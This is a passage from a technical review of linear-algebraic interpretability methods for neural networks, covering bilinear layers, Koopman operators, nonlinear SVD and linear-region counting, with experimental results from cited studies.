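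Deep ConvRFM also draws Gaussian filters with a chosen covariance, but takes that covariance from the AGOP of a kernel machine. *HalfNet* (2026) uses the same idea for training, keeping the underlying random numbers fixed and learning only a low-rank covariance for each layer. Accuracy rises smoothly with the rank, which suggests that much of a trained layer's predictive power lies in a few directions.

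The covariance may also explain the unusual spectra of trained weights, which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney attributed to power laws. In the sixth layer of the seven-layer network, more than 25% of the eigenvalues lay outside the range expected for a random matrix. After Guth and colleagues removed the effect of the covariance, only 8% lay outside it.

### Training as amplification

Guth and colleagues followed the weights of the seven-layer network during training to see why random draws work so well. Along each leading direction of the final covariance, the weights of all the neurons grew by roughly the same factor. The trained weights were therefore close to the random starting weights with a few directions amplified.

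Dandi and colleagues derive similar behaviour for training that starts from very small weights. Let $z_i$ be the input to a layer and $y_i$ the label, for example 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. Ignoring a simpler term that shifts the weights along one fixed direction, a neuron's weights *w* change early in training as

$$w(t)\approx e^{ctB}\,w(0),\qquad B=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,z_iz_i^{T},$$

where *c* is a random number that differs between neurons. The exponential amplifies the leading eigenvectors of *B*, which are the patterns whose squared strength is most strongly related to the label. The random starting weights then determine how each neuron mixes these patterns. Dandi and colleagues offer this as a possible origin of the rainbow structure.

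A classifier for animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 built directly from such eigenvectors beat layer-by-layer gradient descent when there were few images and few training steps. This result supports the account of early training, but the approximation doesn't cover the later stages, when layers influence one another.

### Why standard convolutional networks don't fit

The Gaussian version of the rainbow model fails in narrow networks and in scattering networks trained on ImageNet at the usual widths. Guth and colleagues link the ImageNet failure to earlier findings that neurons in ImageNet networks sometimes specialise in recognisable concepts. A Gaussian model can't explain this specialisation, because any rotation of the directions with equal variance is equally likely.

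Ordinary convolutional networks pose a further problem because they learn their spatial filters, and a covariance isn't enough to describe those filters. In the two-pixel example, if half of a layer's filters are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and the other half are (0, 1) or (0, −1), the covariance is half the identity. Filters drawn from a Gaussian with that covariance point in every direction equally often, so almost none respond to only one pixel. Similarly, a layer with separate detectors for horizontal and vertical edges can have the same covariance as a layer of random blends of the two. Guth and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which could represent each group of filters separately.

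## Replacing the nonlinear units so that the algebra is exact

Averaging over images is necessary only because the frozen linear map changes from image to image, as it also does in B-cos and bias-free networks. Some researchers replace the ReLU with a multiplication, so that one fixed set of matrices describes a layer for every input. Others keep the trained network and look for a larger space in which its layers act linearly.

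### Multiplying instead of switching

A bilinear layer applies two sets of weights to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

If $w$ and $v$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to one output, that output is

$$(w^{T}x)(v^{T}x)=x^{T}(wv^{T})\,x .$$

Swapping $w$ and $v$ doesn't change the product, so we can replace the matrix in the middle with the average of itself and its transpose:

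$$x^{T}Bx,\qquad B=\tfrac12\,(wv^{T}+vw^{T}).$$

$B$ is symmetric, so its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are real and it has a full set of eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another. In terms of these,

$$x^{T}Bx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i^{T}x)^2 .$$

The layer measures how much of each eigenvector the input contains, squares that amount, multiplies it by the eigenvalue and adds the results. $B$ contains only weights, so the same eigenvectors apply to every input.

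The simplest example is the product $x_1x_2$, with *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). Before averaging, the matrix has a single 1 in its upper right corner and both its eigenvalues are zero, which would suggest that the layer does nothing. The symmetric version is

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue ½ along (1, 1) and eigenvalue −½ along (1, −1). Therefore

$$x_1x_2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

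For the input (3, 1), this gives 4 − 1 = 3. The first pattern raises the output and the second lowers it.

Averaging gradients would miss this. The gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2,x_1)$, so if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the average gradient outer product is a multiple of the identity, and every direction has the same eigenvalue.

Squaring also discards the sign of the input, so a bilinear layer gives the same output for *x* and −*x*. Designers can avoid this by appending a constant 1 to the input, which adds linear terms (a pixel times 1) and a constant term (1 times 1).

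### Reading a digit classifier from its weights

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, developed the eigenvector method, following a suggestion by Lee Sharkey that bilinear layers should be easier to interpret. They trained small networks on MNIST, each with a linear layer, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer, all fully connected. The score for a digit is a weighted sum of the bilinear layer's outputs. A weighted sum of symmetric matrices is symmetric, so each digit has a single matrix

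$$Q=\sum_a u_aB_a ,$$

where $u_a$ is the weight that the digit's score gives to output *a*. The eigenvectors of $Q$ can be displayed as images.

Many of the leading eigenvectors looked like the whole digit, and others looked like one of its strokes. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by less than one percent. When Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different random weights, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit matched between networks with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

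Even though the algebra is exact, the eigenvectors can be hard to read as images. Without regularization, they were noisy and had large values near the border, where MNIST images are almost always blank. Training with weight decay, and with random noise added between the layers, made them much clearer. The noise alone also raised accuracy slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%.

A single eigenvector can also be misleading. For the digit 1, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responded to a horizontal line across the middle, so it probably cancels the response to 4s.

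Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector may mix several features. One reason is that squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 showed 1s with one slant in its positive part and 1s with another slant in its negative part. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, which can split one feature among several of them. They expect the problem to be worse when each input contains only a few of many possible features. For example, if every digit occupied only one quarter of its image, an eigenvector would probably show unrelated shapes in all four quarters.

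*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study by the same group, tested whether the eigenvectors affect classification. It used the weights to construct patterns that should make the network classify an image as a particular digit, without running the network or training anything. Adding a pattern for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and more of the wrong answers were 3s. This is better evidence that the eigenvectors affect classification than their resemblance to digits is, especially as the patterns don't look like a 3.

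They also tried a task with a known rule. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or the same image with light and dark reversed. The trained network had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image. The task suited the method, though, because a squared match with one pattern is almost exactly the rule the network had to learn.

### Bilinear convolution in a maze-solving network

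Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, extended the method to convolutional networks. They simplified IMPALA, a network design for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The simplified network has three stages, each with a convolution, max pooling and two residual blocks, followed by fully connected layers that determine the agent's next move. In the bilinear variant, Bimpala, bilinear versions replace the convolutions and fully connected layers that had ReLUs.

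They trained both networks on the easy levels of four games from ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Bimpala matched the ReLU network on Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball, and sometimes did better. In Maze, which they used for the analysis, the player is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese.

A bilinear convolution has two filters for each output channel. It slides both over the image and multiplies the two resulting feature maps position by position. A patch of *K* × *K* pixels with *n* channels is a list of *nK*² numbers, so the symmetric matrix for one output channel has *nK*² rows and columns, and it is the same at every position. With 3×3 filters and 16 channels, for instance, it is 144 by 144. Its eigenvectors have the shape of filters, and Oozeer and colleagues call them eigenfilters. For a weighted combination *u* of the output channels, the layer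 computes

$$Q_u(X)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(f_i*X)^2 ,$$

where $f_i*X$ is the feature map that the eigenfilter $f_i$ produces from the input $X$. Working with patches avoids the waves that appear when we decompose a convolutional layer's action on the whole image.

The method requires a choice of *u*. In a digit classifier the class scores provide one, but the middle of a maze-solving network has no obvious equivalent. Oozeer and colleagues used a probe, a linear classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations. They trained it to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position from 2,000 without cheese. They arranged the probe's weights in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, and took its SVD, which splits the probe into pairs of a channel mix and a spatial map. They then used each channel mix as *u* for the preceding bilinear layer and ranked the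 eigenfilters by the size of the eigenvalue times the singular value of the channel mix.

The first channel mix explained 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 mixes to explain 90%. In the first mix, the leading positive eigenfilter responded to many parts of the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The leading negative eigenfilter suppressed the other responses without cancelling the one to the cheese, so the two together act as a cheese detector.

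It is less clear that the agent depends on this detector. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks detected the cheese with F1 scores (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 99.88% to 100%, but a probe on the first convolution also scored 99.88%. Probes on what the bilinear convolutions added, without the skip connections, scored between 0% and 69%. So the network seems to carry most of the information about the cheese forward along its skip connections, and a good probe score after a block is weak evidence that the block computed anything about cheese.

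Oozeer and colleagues tested this more directly by removing eigenfilters and letting the agent play. They used 20 fixed mazes and limited each attempt to 200 steps. Without the last bilinear convolution, the agent still solved the mazes but took more steps. They then varied how many of the top eigenfilters they kept per channel in all the convolutional layers. With none, the agent failed. With one, it succeeded but made some wrong moves, and with two it performed as well as the full network.

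The success with two eigenfilters follows from the algebra and would occur in any bilinear layer. If *p* and *q* are a channel's two filters, its matrix ½(*pqᵀ* + *qpᵀ*) has at most two non-zero eigenvalues,

$$\tfrac12\big(p^{T}q\pm\|p\|\,\|q\|\big),$$

so two eigenfilters reproduce the channel exactly. Oozeer and colleagues also found only two non-zero eigenvalues per channel in the spectra, and took this as a sign that single channels are an uninformative basis. But a layer with random weights would have given the same spectra.

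The ablation of the final decision is more informative. Many eigenvectors in the last bilinear layer had sizeable eigenvalues for the agent's moves, but the agent still succeeded nearly 100% of the time when its choice depended only on the squared dot product of the layer's input with the top eigenvector for each move.

None of these ablations removed the cheese eigenfilters, so they did not test whether the mouse relies on this detector to find the cheese. Oozeer and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also found that the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly were seldom informative. Bimpala still uses max pooling, which selects different activations for different inputs, so the algebra is exact within each bilinear layer but not across the whole network.

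### Each layer doubles the degree

A bilinear layer produces polynomials of degree 2. A second bilinear layer multiplies two of these together to produce degree 4, and *L* layers produce degree 2*ᴸ*, which is 1,024 for ten layers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the matrix of a quadratic function of the image has 614,656 entries. The corresponding table for degree 4 has about 380 billion entries and no longer has the structure of a matrix with eigenvectors.

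Pearce and colleagues dealt with this in *Weight-based Decomposition* by working backwards from the output. They found the eigenvectors of the last layer and used each one as the output direction for the layer before. With two layers, a digit's score becomes

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(\sum_j\mu_{ij}\,(e_{ij}^{T}x)^2\Big)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the second layer and $\mu_{ij}$ and $e_{ij}$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors that the first layer has for each of them. In a network 300 units wide, this means up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and every further layer multiplies the number by 300.

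Each digit in their two-layer network typically had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the patterns that raised the score through the positive eigenvalue had sharp lines specific to a 6, while vague 6-like shapes lowered the score through the negative eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this separates true 6s from lookalikes, which match the vague shapes but not the sharp lines. They don't expect the method to work for large networks without improvement.

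Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the branching by ranking the directions between layers by their effect on the network's final output. Their algorithm first rewrites the layers so that all the stretching happens at the output, without changing what the network computes. For each connection between layers, it then uses the weights to build a matrix that measures how strongly each hidden direction affects the output. The eigenvectors of this matrix rank the directions, and the algorithm can discard the weakest. It never writes out the full polynomial, and its running time grows linearly with the number of layers.

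They tested the algorithm on fully connected networks trained on SVHN, using greyscale versions of its photographs of house numbers. In a three-layer network with 256 hidden dimensions, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Decomposing each layer separately gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229, whereas the new algorithm, which also accounts for what later layers do with each direction, gave between 2.1 and 13.3.

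In the first two layers, about 90% of the size of the weights came from products with the constant 1, so these layers were mostly linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels by matrix multiplication, and the pictures they got looked like typical digits.

The near-linearity that made this possible may be due to the task, for which depth hardly mattered. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

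| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 83.8 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| ReLU | 85.7 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

A purely linear model reached only 23% accuracy, and the second and third bilinear layers together added 1.6 points, so nearly all of the benefit of nonlinearity came from the first bilinear layer. In a network whose later layers contributed more, the early layers might not be nearly linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret. The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than the ReLU networks.

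*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the algebra of deep bilinear networks to compare two networks. Its score, tensor similarity, is the cosine between the two networks' full polynomials, computed layer by layer without writing the polynomials out. The score equals 1 only if the networks give the same output for every possible input, up to a positive factor. For ReLU networks, researchers usually have to compare outputs on a sample of inputs.

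In one experiment, they trained a network on SVHN and then continued the training, labelling every image with a small black diamond in its corner as a 9. This gave the network a hidden flaw, known as a backdoor. Comparing outputs on ordinary images missed the change, because those images don't contain the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change and traced it to the score for 9.

The score measures whether two networks agree, but not what either computes. It is equivalent to comparing their outputs on random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph. A score of exactly 1 therefore guarantees that the networks behave the same, but a score slightly below 1 could hide a difference that matters for real images.

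### Approximating a network that already exists

All these methods explain a network built for the purpose. Pearce and colleagues showed that some existing networks can be converted. They retrained TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model, while gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gates, and reached about the loss they expected of a bilinear model trained from scratch. But TinyLlama's layers already multiplied two sets of results together, unlike an ordinary convolution followed by a ReLU. The converted model is a new network, so explaining it doesn't fully explain the old one.

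Another approach keeps the network unchanged and analyzes a simpler function that approximates it. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates a trained, fully connected ReLU network with the best-fitting linear or quadratic function, calculated by formula for an assumed distribution of inputs. The quadratic function has eigenvectors, like a bilinear layer. On MNIST, these were easiest to interpret after about 4,000 to 16,000 training steps, and the network started to overfit after that. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies quadratic functions to the activations of existing models, instead of their weights, to find curved structures that a set of straight directions would break up.

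### Linear operators on a larger set of functions

A third approach, from the study of dynamical systems, represents a nonlinear layer as a linear operator. Suppose a layer turns the state *x*, meaning the numbers that enter it, into *F*(*x*). Instead of following the state itself, we follow functions of the state. The Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ takes any function *f* and returns the function that gives the value of *f* one layer later:

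$$(\mathcal Kf)(x)=f(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even when *F* isn't, because

$$\mathcal K(af+bg)(x)=a\,f(F(x))+b\,g(F(x)).$$

However, it acts on all possible functions, which form an infinite-dimensional space. Researchers therefore choose a finite list of functions, called a dictionary, and find the matrix that best predicts the functions' values after the layer from their values before it.

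For a single ReLU, a dictionary of two functions is enough: the number *x* itself and *r* = max(0, *x*). After the ReLU, the state is *r*, and applying a ReLU to *r* gives *r* again. Writing *x*′ and *r*′ for the values of the two functions after the layer, we have

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\r'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\r\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is exact for every input, but computing *r* already requires a ReLU, so the nonlinearity has moved from the layer into the dictionary. The method is useful only if a small, simple dictionary, chosen without copying the network's own units, predicts the layer's output well.

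Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, tested this on a fully connected ReLU network for MNIST with five hidden layers of 20 units. They replaced everything between the first and last hidden layers, including all the ReLUs, with a single matrix acting on a dictionary of functions of the 20 numbers in the first hidden layer. Some dictionaries contained products of these numbers, and others contained radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on states that occurred in training.

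| Dictionary | Number of functions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and the 20 numbers | 21 | 79.71% |
| Products of up to two numbers | 231 | 93.54% |
| Radial basis functions | 231 | 94.69% |
| Products of up to three numbers | 1,771 | 95.67% |
| Radial basis functions | 1,771 | 96.01% |
| Original network | – | 95.62% |

An ordinary linear map with a constant was 16 points less accurate than the original network, and adding products of two numbers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The middle layers therefore need little nonlinearity beyond a quadratic function for this task. The two largest dictionaries did slightly better than the original network. This may be because Sugishita and colleagues fitted the matrix only to training images that the network had classified correctly, so the fit used some information about the true labels.

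The matrix classified some examples correctly even though several of the 20 numbers it predicted for the hidden state were clearly wrong. Sugishita and colleagues point out that the prediction can be rough because the answer depends only on which output is largest. When they applied an SVD to the matrix, about ten singular values preserved most of its accuracy.

Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, replaced one layer at a time. They used the recent history of the state as their dictionary. An input passes through each layer only once, so they created a history by inserting ten extra layers before the one they wanted to replace and training these to leave the network's output almost unchanged. They then used a linear operator to predict the replaced layer's output from the sequence of earlier states.

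On a simple task of assigning points to the two halves of a yin-yang symbol, the original network was 98.4% accurate. Replacing the first, second or third hidden layer gave 91.3%, 75.8% and 97.3%. On MNIST, the original accuracy was 97.2%, and the replacements gave 92.04%, 94.81% and 95.80%. Cutting the history to a single step reduced the accuracy after replacing the last hidden layer of the MNIST network from 95.80% to 28.22%. But the ten inserted layers that produce the history have their own ReLUs. The procedure removes one nonlinear layer and adds ten, so it provides little evidence of how much nonlinearity the original layer needed.

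Both studies used fully connected networks, and Aswani and colleagues leave convolutions to future work. The size of the dictionary would be a serious obstacle. For a representation of 16,384 numbers, as in Li and Papyan's convolutional ResNets, a dictionary of products of up to two numbers would have about 134 million functions. Restricting the products to small patches, as bilinear convolution does, would greatly reduce the number of functions.

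### When the spectrum is unique

If we want to interpret the eigenvalues of a Koopman matrix, they should depend on the network and not on how we estimated them. In the single-ReLU example, a dictionary with *x* and *r* gives the eigenvalues 0 and 1, while a dictionary with *r* alone gives only 1. Both matrices are exact, so the spectrum depends at least partly on which functions are in the dictionary.

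Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, prove when this choice is the only source of ambiguity. The key condition is that the dictionary is closed, meaning that any weighted sum of its functions, evaluated one layer ahead, is again a weighted sum of its functions. The functions must also be linearly independent. The matrix is then unique up to a change of coordinates, and its eigenvalues are unique up to their order. The error in eigenvalues estimated from *M* samples shrinks as 1/√*M*.

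Their theory describes language transformers, in which each word's state also receives input from other words. The uniqueness proof assumes that this input is uncorrelated with the state, but in the three models they tested, some combinations of the two had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. Correcting for this moved the eigenvalues by five to nine times the smallest difference the measurements could resolve. The dictionaries used in practice are also only approximately closed. The estimates still converged in all three models, and in the largest, Qwen3-8B-Base, at the predicted rate.

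Dhor and Chen conclude that the spectrum can serve as a fingerprint of a model but doesn't break it into understandable parts. They used a well-studied grammatical task to test how well different directions predicted the effect of removing parts of a model. The directions from the Koopman matrix did better than random ones but worse than the principal components of the activations. Their test for whether two models share a spectrum also classed two models as different when they had the same design but were trained from different random weights.

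### A singular value decomposition for nonlinear maps

Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, factor a whole network at once, for all inputs. Their decomposition is

$$f(x)=U\Sigma\,v(x).$$

*U* and Σ have the same roles as in an ordinary SVD, but *v* is a nonlinear function. It maps different inputs to different points and preserves the length of each input, so ‖*v*(*x*)‖ = ‖*x*‖.

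The theorem requires that *f*(0) = 0 and that the norm of the output never exceeds some fixed multiple of the norm of the input. Brown and colleagues prove that convolutional networks, ResNets and U-Nets meet these conditions if the pixel values stay within fixed limits and we measure inputs and outputs relative to a reference image and its output.

The proof gives a recipe for *v*. For a network with *m* outputs, choose each gain $\sigma_i$ large enough that

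$$\gamma(x)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f_i(x)^2}{\sigma_i^2\,\|x\|^2}$$

is always positive. Their formula for *v* then simplifies to

$$v(x)=\Big(\frac{f_1(x)}{\sigma_1},\dots,\frac{f_m(x)}{\sigma_m},\;\sqrt{\gamma(x)}\,x\Big).$$

The first *m* entries are the network's outputs divided by the gains. The rest is a copy of the input, scaled down to give the whole vector the required length. Σ multiplies the first *m* entries by the gains and discards the copy.

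For a single ReLU with a gain of 2, the input 2 becomes (1, √3), which also has length 2. Doubling the first entry gives the correct output, 2. The input −2 becomes (0, −2), so the output is 0. Any other gain above 1 would also work.

The theorem applies to nearly every network because this *v* contains the entire network. The gains from the recipe aren't unique, and we can't learn how a particular network works from the fact that the decomposition exists. Brown and colleagues note that the recipe doesn't return the ordinary SVD even when *f* is linear. The map *v* is only guaranteed to preserve lengths, so it can change the distance between points. In the example, the inputs 2 and −2 are 4 apart, but *v* sends them to points only about 3.86 apart.

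Brown and colleagues extend the idea by training networks to have this form. In their NLSVDNet, a nonlinear part *g* produces a feature vector as long as the input, and a linear layer *K* turns the features into class scores. A second network learns to recover the input from the features. The SVD of *K* separates feature directions that affect the scores from those that don't. They changed the features only along the directions that don't affect the scores, then converted the results back into varied images meant to have the same scores.

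The spectrum of *K* also reflected the training data. When one class was heavily over-represented, the leading singular direction lined up with that class. As the imbalance grew, that direction's share of the signal in images of the class rose from about 0.1 to about 0.95 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a privacy test on CIFAR-10, an attack that tries to tell which images were in the training set scored 0.635 against NLSVDNet and 0.696 against a convolutional network, where guessing scores 0.5. But when Brown and colleagues trained the same NLSVDNet design with an ordinary objective, the attack's score rose to 0.736, so NLSVDNet's advantage came from the training method, not the factorised design.

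In all of these experiments, Brown and colleagues interpret an ordinary SVD of the last layer. That layer acts on features from *g*, whose layers are as nonlinear as before.

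## How far one linear map reaches, and what it costs

Most convolutional networks have ReLUs or smooth units, so an analyst who wants to describe one with a matrix has to compute the matrix at a particular image. The matrix is exact only for inputs with the same activation pattern, and for an ordinary-sized photograph it can have billions of entries. Its value as an explanation depends on how much the image can change before the matrix is wrong, and on how much of the matrix is practical to compute.

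### How depth can multiply regions

On a line, *m* ReLUs in one layer have at most *m* switching points, which makes *m* + 1 linear pieces. Later layers can multiply the pieces because earlier ones can fold the line. For example, two ReLUs can compute

$$t(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big).$$

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *t* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second such layer therefore runs through its full range twice, so *t*(*t*(*x*)) has four pieces. Ten such layers use 20 units and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

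*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general principle that a layer can map several parts of its input space onto the same outputs, so whatever later layers do to one part they also do to the others. The argument also covers convolutional networks.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found an exact count of the linear regions for a single convolutional layer. Their simplest example has three inputs and filters two inputs wide, which fit in two places. With eight filters, the layer has 16 units and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable activation patterns, but only 585 occur. Most of the others are impossible because 16 flat boundaries can't cut three-dimensional space into more than 697 pieces. The convolution removes another 112, one for each of the 2 × 56 ways to choose three filters at the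 same position. Three boundaries at the same position don't normally meet in a point, because they all ignore the same input.

For one layer, the average number of regions over random weights equals the maximum, so almost any weights give the same number and training can only move the boundaries. For deeper networks, Xiong and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds on the maximum, which can be far apart. For a two-layer network with four inputs, the bounds are 4,680 and 819,115. When the researchers sampled two billion inputs with random weights, they found 4,822 regions. They also prove that, for a given number of weights, a deep convolutional network can have far more regions than a shallow one.

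### Why trained networks stay below the maximum

The folding example is fragile. If *t* peaked at 0.4 instead of 1, its output would never reach the next layer's switching point at ½, and the later layers would add no pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows the same weakness in a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that needs only 3*n* + 4 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants destroyed most of the teeth.

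In a second paper, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove a limit on the average number of regions in networks with random weights. With *N* units and *n* inputs, where *N* is at least *n*, the average per unit of input volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}.$$

The constant *T* depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the additive constants. The number of layers doesn't appear.

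A unit creates a boundary only where the number it receives crosses its threshold. To create many boundaries along a line, that number would have to cross the threshold repeatedly. This requires either very large gradients or precisely coordinated ones, and random weights are unlikely to produce either.

Training could in principle find such weights, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in trained networks. On MNIST, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training. They then trained a network with 96 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training, and memorising raised the count by only a small factor.

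All of these networks were fully connected, and the theorem excludes shared weights. Hanin and Rolnick believe it extends to convolutional networks but haven't checked the details.

"Surprisingly few" also applies mainly to lines and planes. When a network has fewer units than inputs, the theorem's limit is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns. The limit is lower when units outnumber inputs, as in VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million ReLUs and 150,528 inputs for a 224×224 photograph. Even then, with *T* = 1, the formula gives a number with about 360,000 digits.

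For someone studying one image, the distance to the nearest boundary matters more than the total. For a ReLU network, it is

$$\min_z\frac{|z(x)-b_z|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|},$$

where *z*(*x*) is the number a unit receives and $b_z$ is its threshold. Hanin and Rolnick found average distances between about 0.4/*N* and 1.5/*N* in their MNIST networks, both before and after training.

If the same rule held for VGG-16, the nearest boundary would be at most about 0.0000001 away. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file is 1/255, more than 35,000 times that distance. Almost any change the file could record would probably move the photograph into a new region. This is a long extrapolation from small networks, but it suggests that the exact region around a photograph is too small to be useful in practice.

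### Drawing and counting regions

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) draws the exact regions on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. The slice often passes through three images, so every point on it is a blend of the three. Each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the slice into pieces. Inside each piece, the first layer is a fixed affine map, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines and cut the piece further. The method repeats this for every layer. It can also draw the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer.

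The method found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs. Finding 1,000 regions for a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters took about seven minutes. For simplicity, Humayun and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in their VGG networks.

Humayun and colleagues also compared architectures on the same slice. A fully connected MNIST network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional one with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. They attribute the difference to the reuse of each filter across the image. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's results, since that reuse creates many units from few weights.

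A slice covers two dimensions out of thousands. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) count regions in more than two dimensions. They start with a box of inputs and use linear programming, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to find which units switch inside it. They then step from each region to its neighbours until they find no new regions, and repeat the search inside every region for the next layer.

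The count is exact, but the computation it requires grows very quickly with the number of inputs. One layer of 64 units had 742 regions with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five. In the worst case, the running time grows as the width raised to a power that includes the number of inputs times the number of layers. Wei and colleagues tabulate exact counts only up to five inputs.

Wei and colleagues conclude that depth greatly increases the number of regions. But they added layers of a fixed width, so their deeper networks also had more units. Rearranging their figures to compare networks with 64 units gives a different picture:

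| Arrangement of 64 units | Regions, 3 inputs | Regions, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| Two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| Four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

Depth made little consistent difference when the number of units was fixed, as Hanin and Rolnick predicted. But training had a larger effect than in their experiments. In a network with four skip connections, the count rose from 5,658 after 100 passes through the data to 21,263 after 5,000.

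Wei and colleagues drew the regions of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST along two randomly chosen input dimensions. The boundaries often formed a grid, whereas those of fully connected networks looked irregular. They suggest that convolution encourages more orderly functions. A simpler explanation is that two random pixels are usually far apart, which means many early-layer units receive only one of them. The boundary of such a unit is parallel to an axis of the plot. An untrained convolutional network should therefore show a similar grid.

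### The polytope lens

If a single region is too small to be useful, a group of neighbouring regions might be a better unit of explanation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes this, building on Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk's work describing ReLU networks as splines.

A spline is a function made of simple pieces. Each ReLU returns the larger of two affine functions, 0 and $w^Tx+b$, and max pooling returns the largest of several. Every output of a layer therefore has the form

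$$\max_r\,(a_r^Tx+b_r).$$

Taking the maximum selects the right piece without a separate list of regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk call such a layer a max-affine spline operator, and a network is a chain of them. Black and colleagues call the activation pattern over some or all of the layers a "spline code".

They were looking for an alternative to neurons and directions. A neuron in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction in a hidden layer may have a clearer meaning, but that meaning can change with the strength of the activation. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's prediction changed to "cheetah".

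Two regions that share a boundary differ in only one unit. Unless that unit has unusually large weights, the network applies nearly the same map in both. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. They expected trained networks to have more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class.

They tested this in InceptionV1, starting from a late layer, inception5a, whose input has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 numbers. For each pair of images, they divided the number of units whose states differed by the distance between the two activations. This density of boundaries was higher for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. On paths between images of different classes, the density had a weak tendency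 to peak where the network's prediction changed several times.

The measure compares only the endpoints, so it misses any unit that switches on and off again in between. It also gives every unit the same weight, including units that barely affect the answer.

Black and colleagues had less success with their prediction that, as they scaled an activation, the network's answer would change where boundaries were dense. They found a dense band about halfway between the activation and zero, but when they scaled the activation up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

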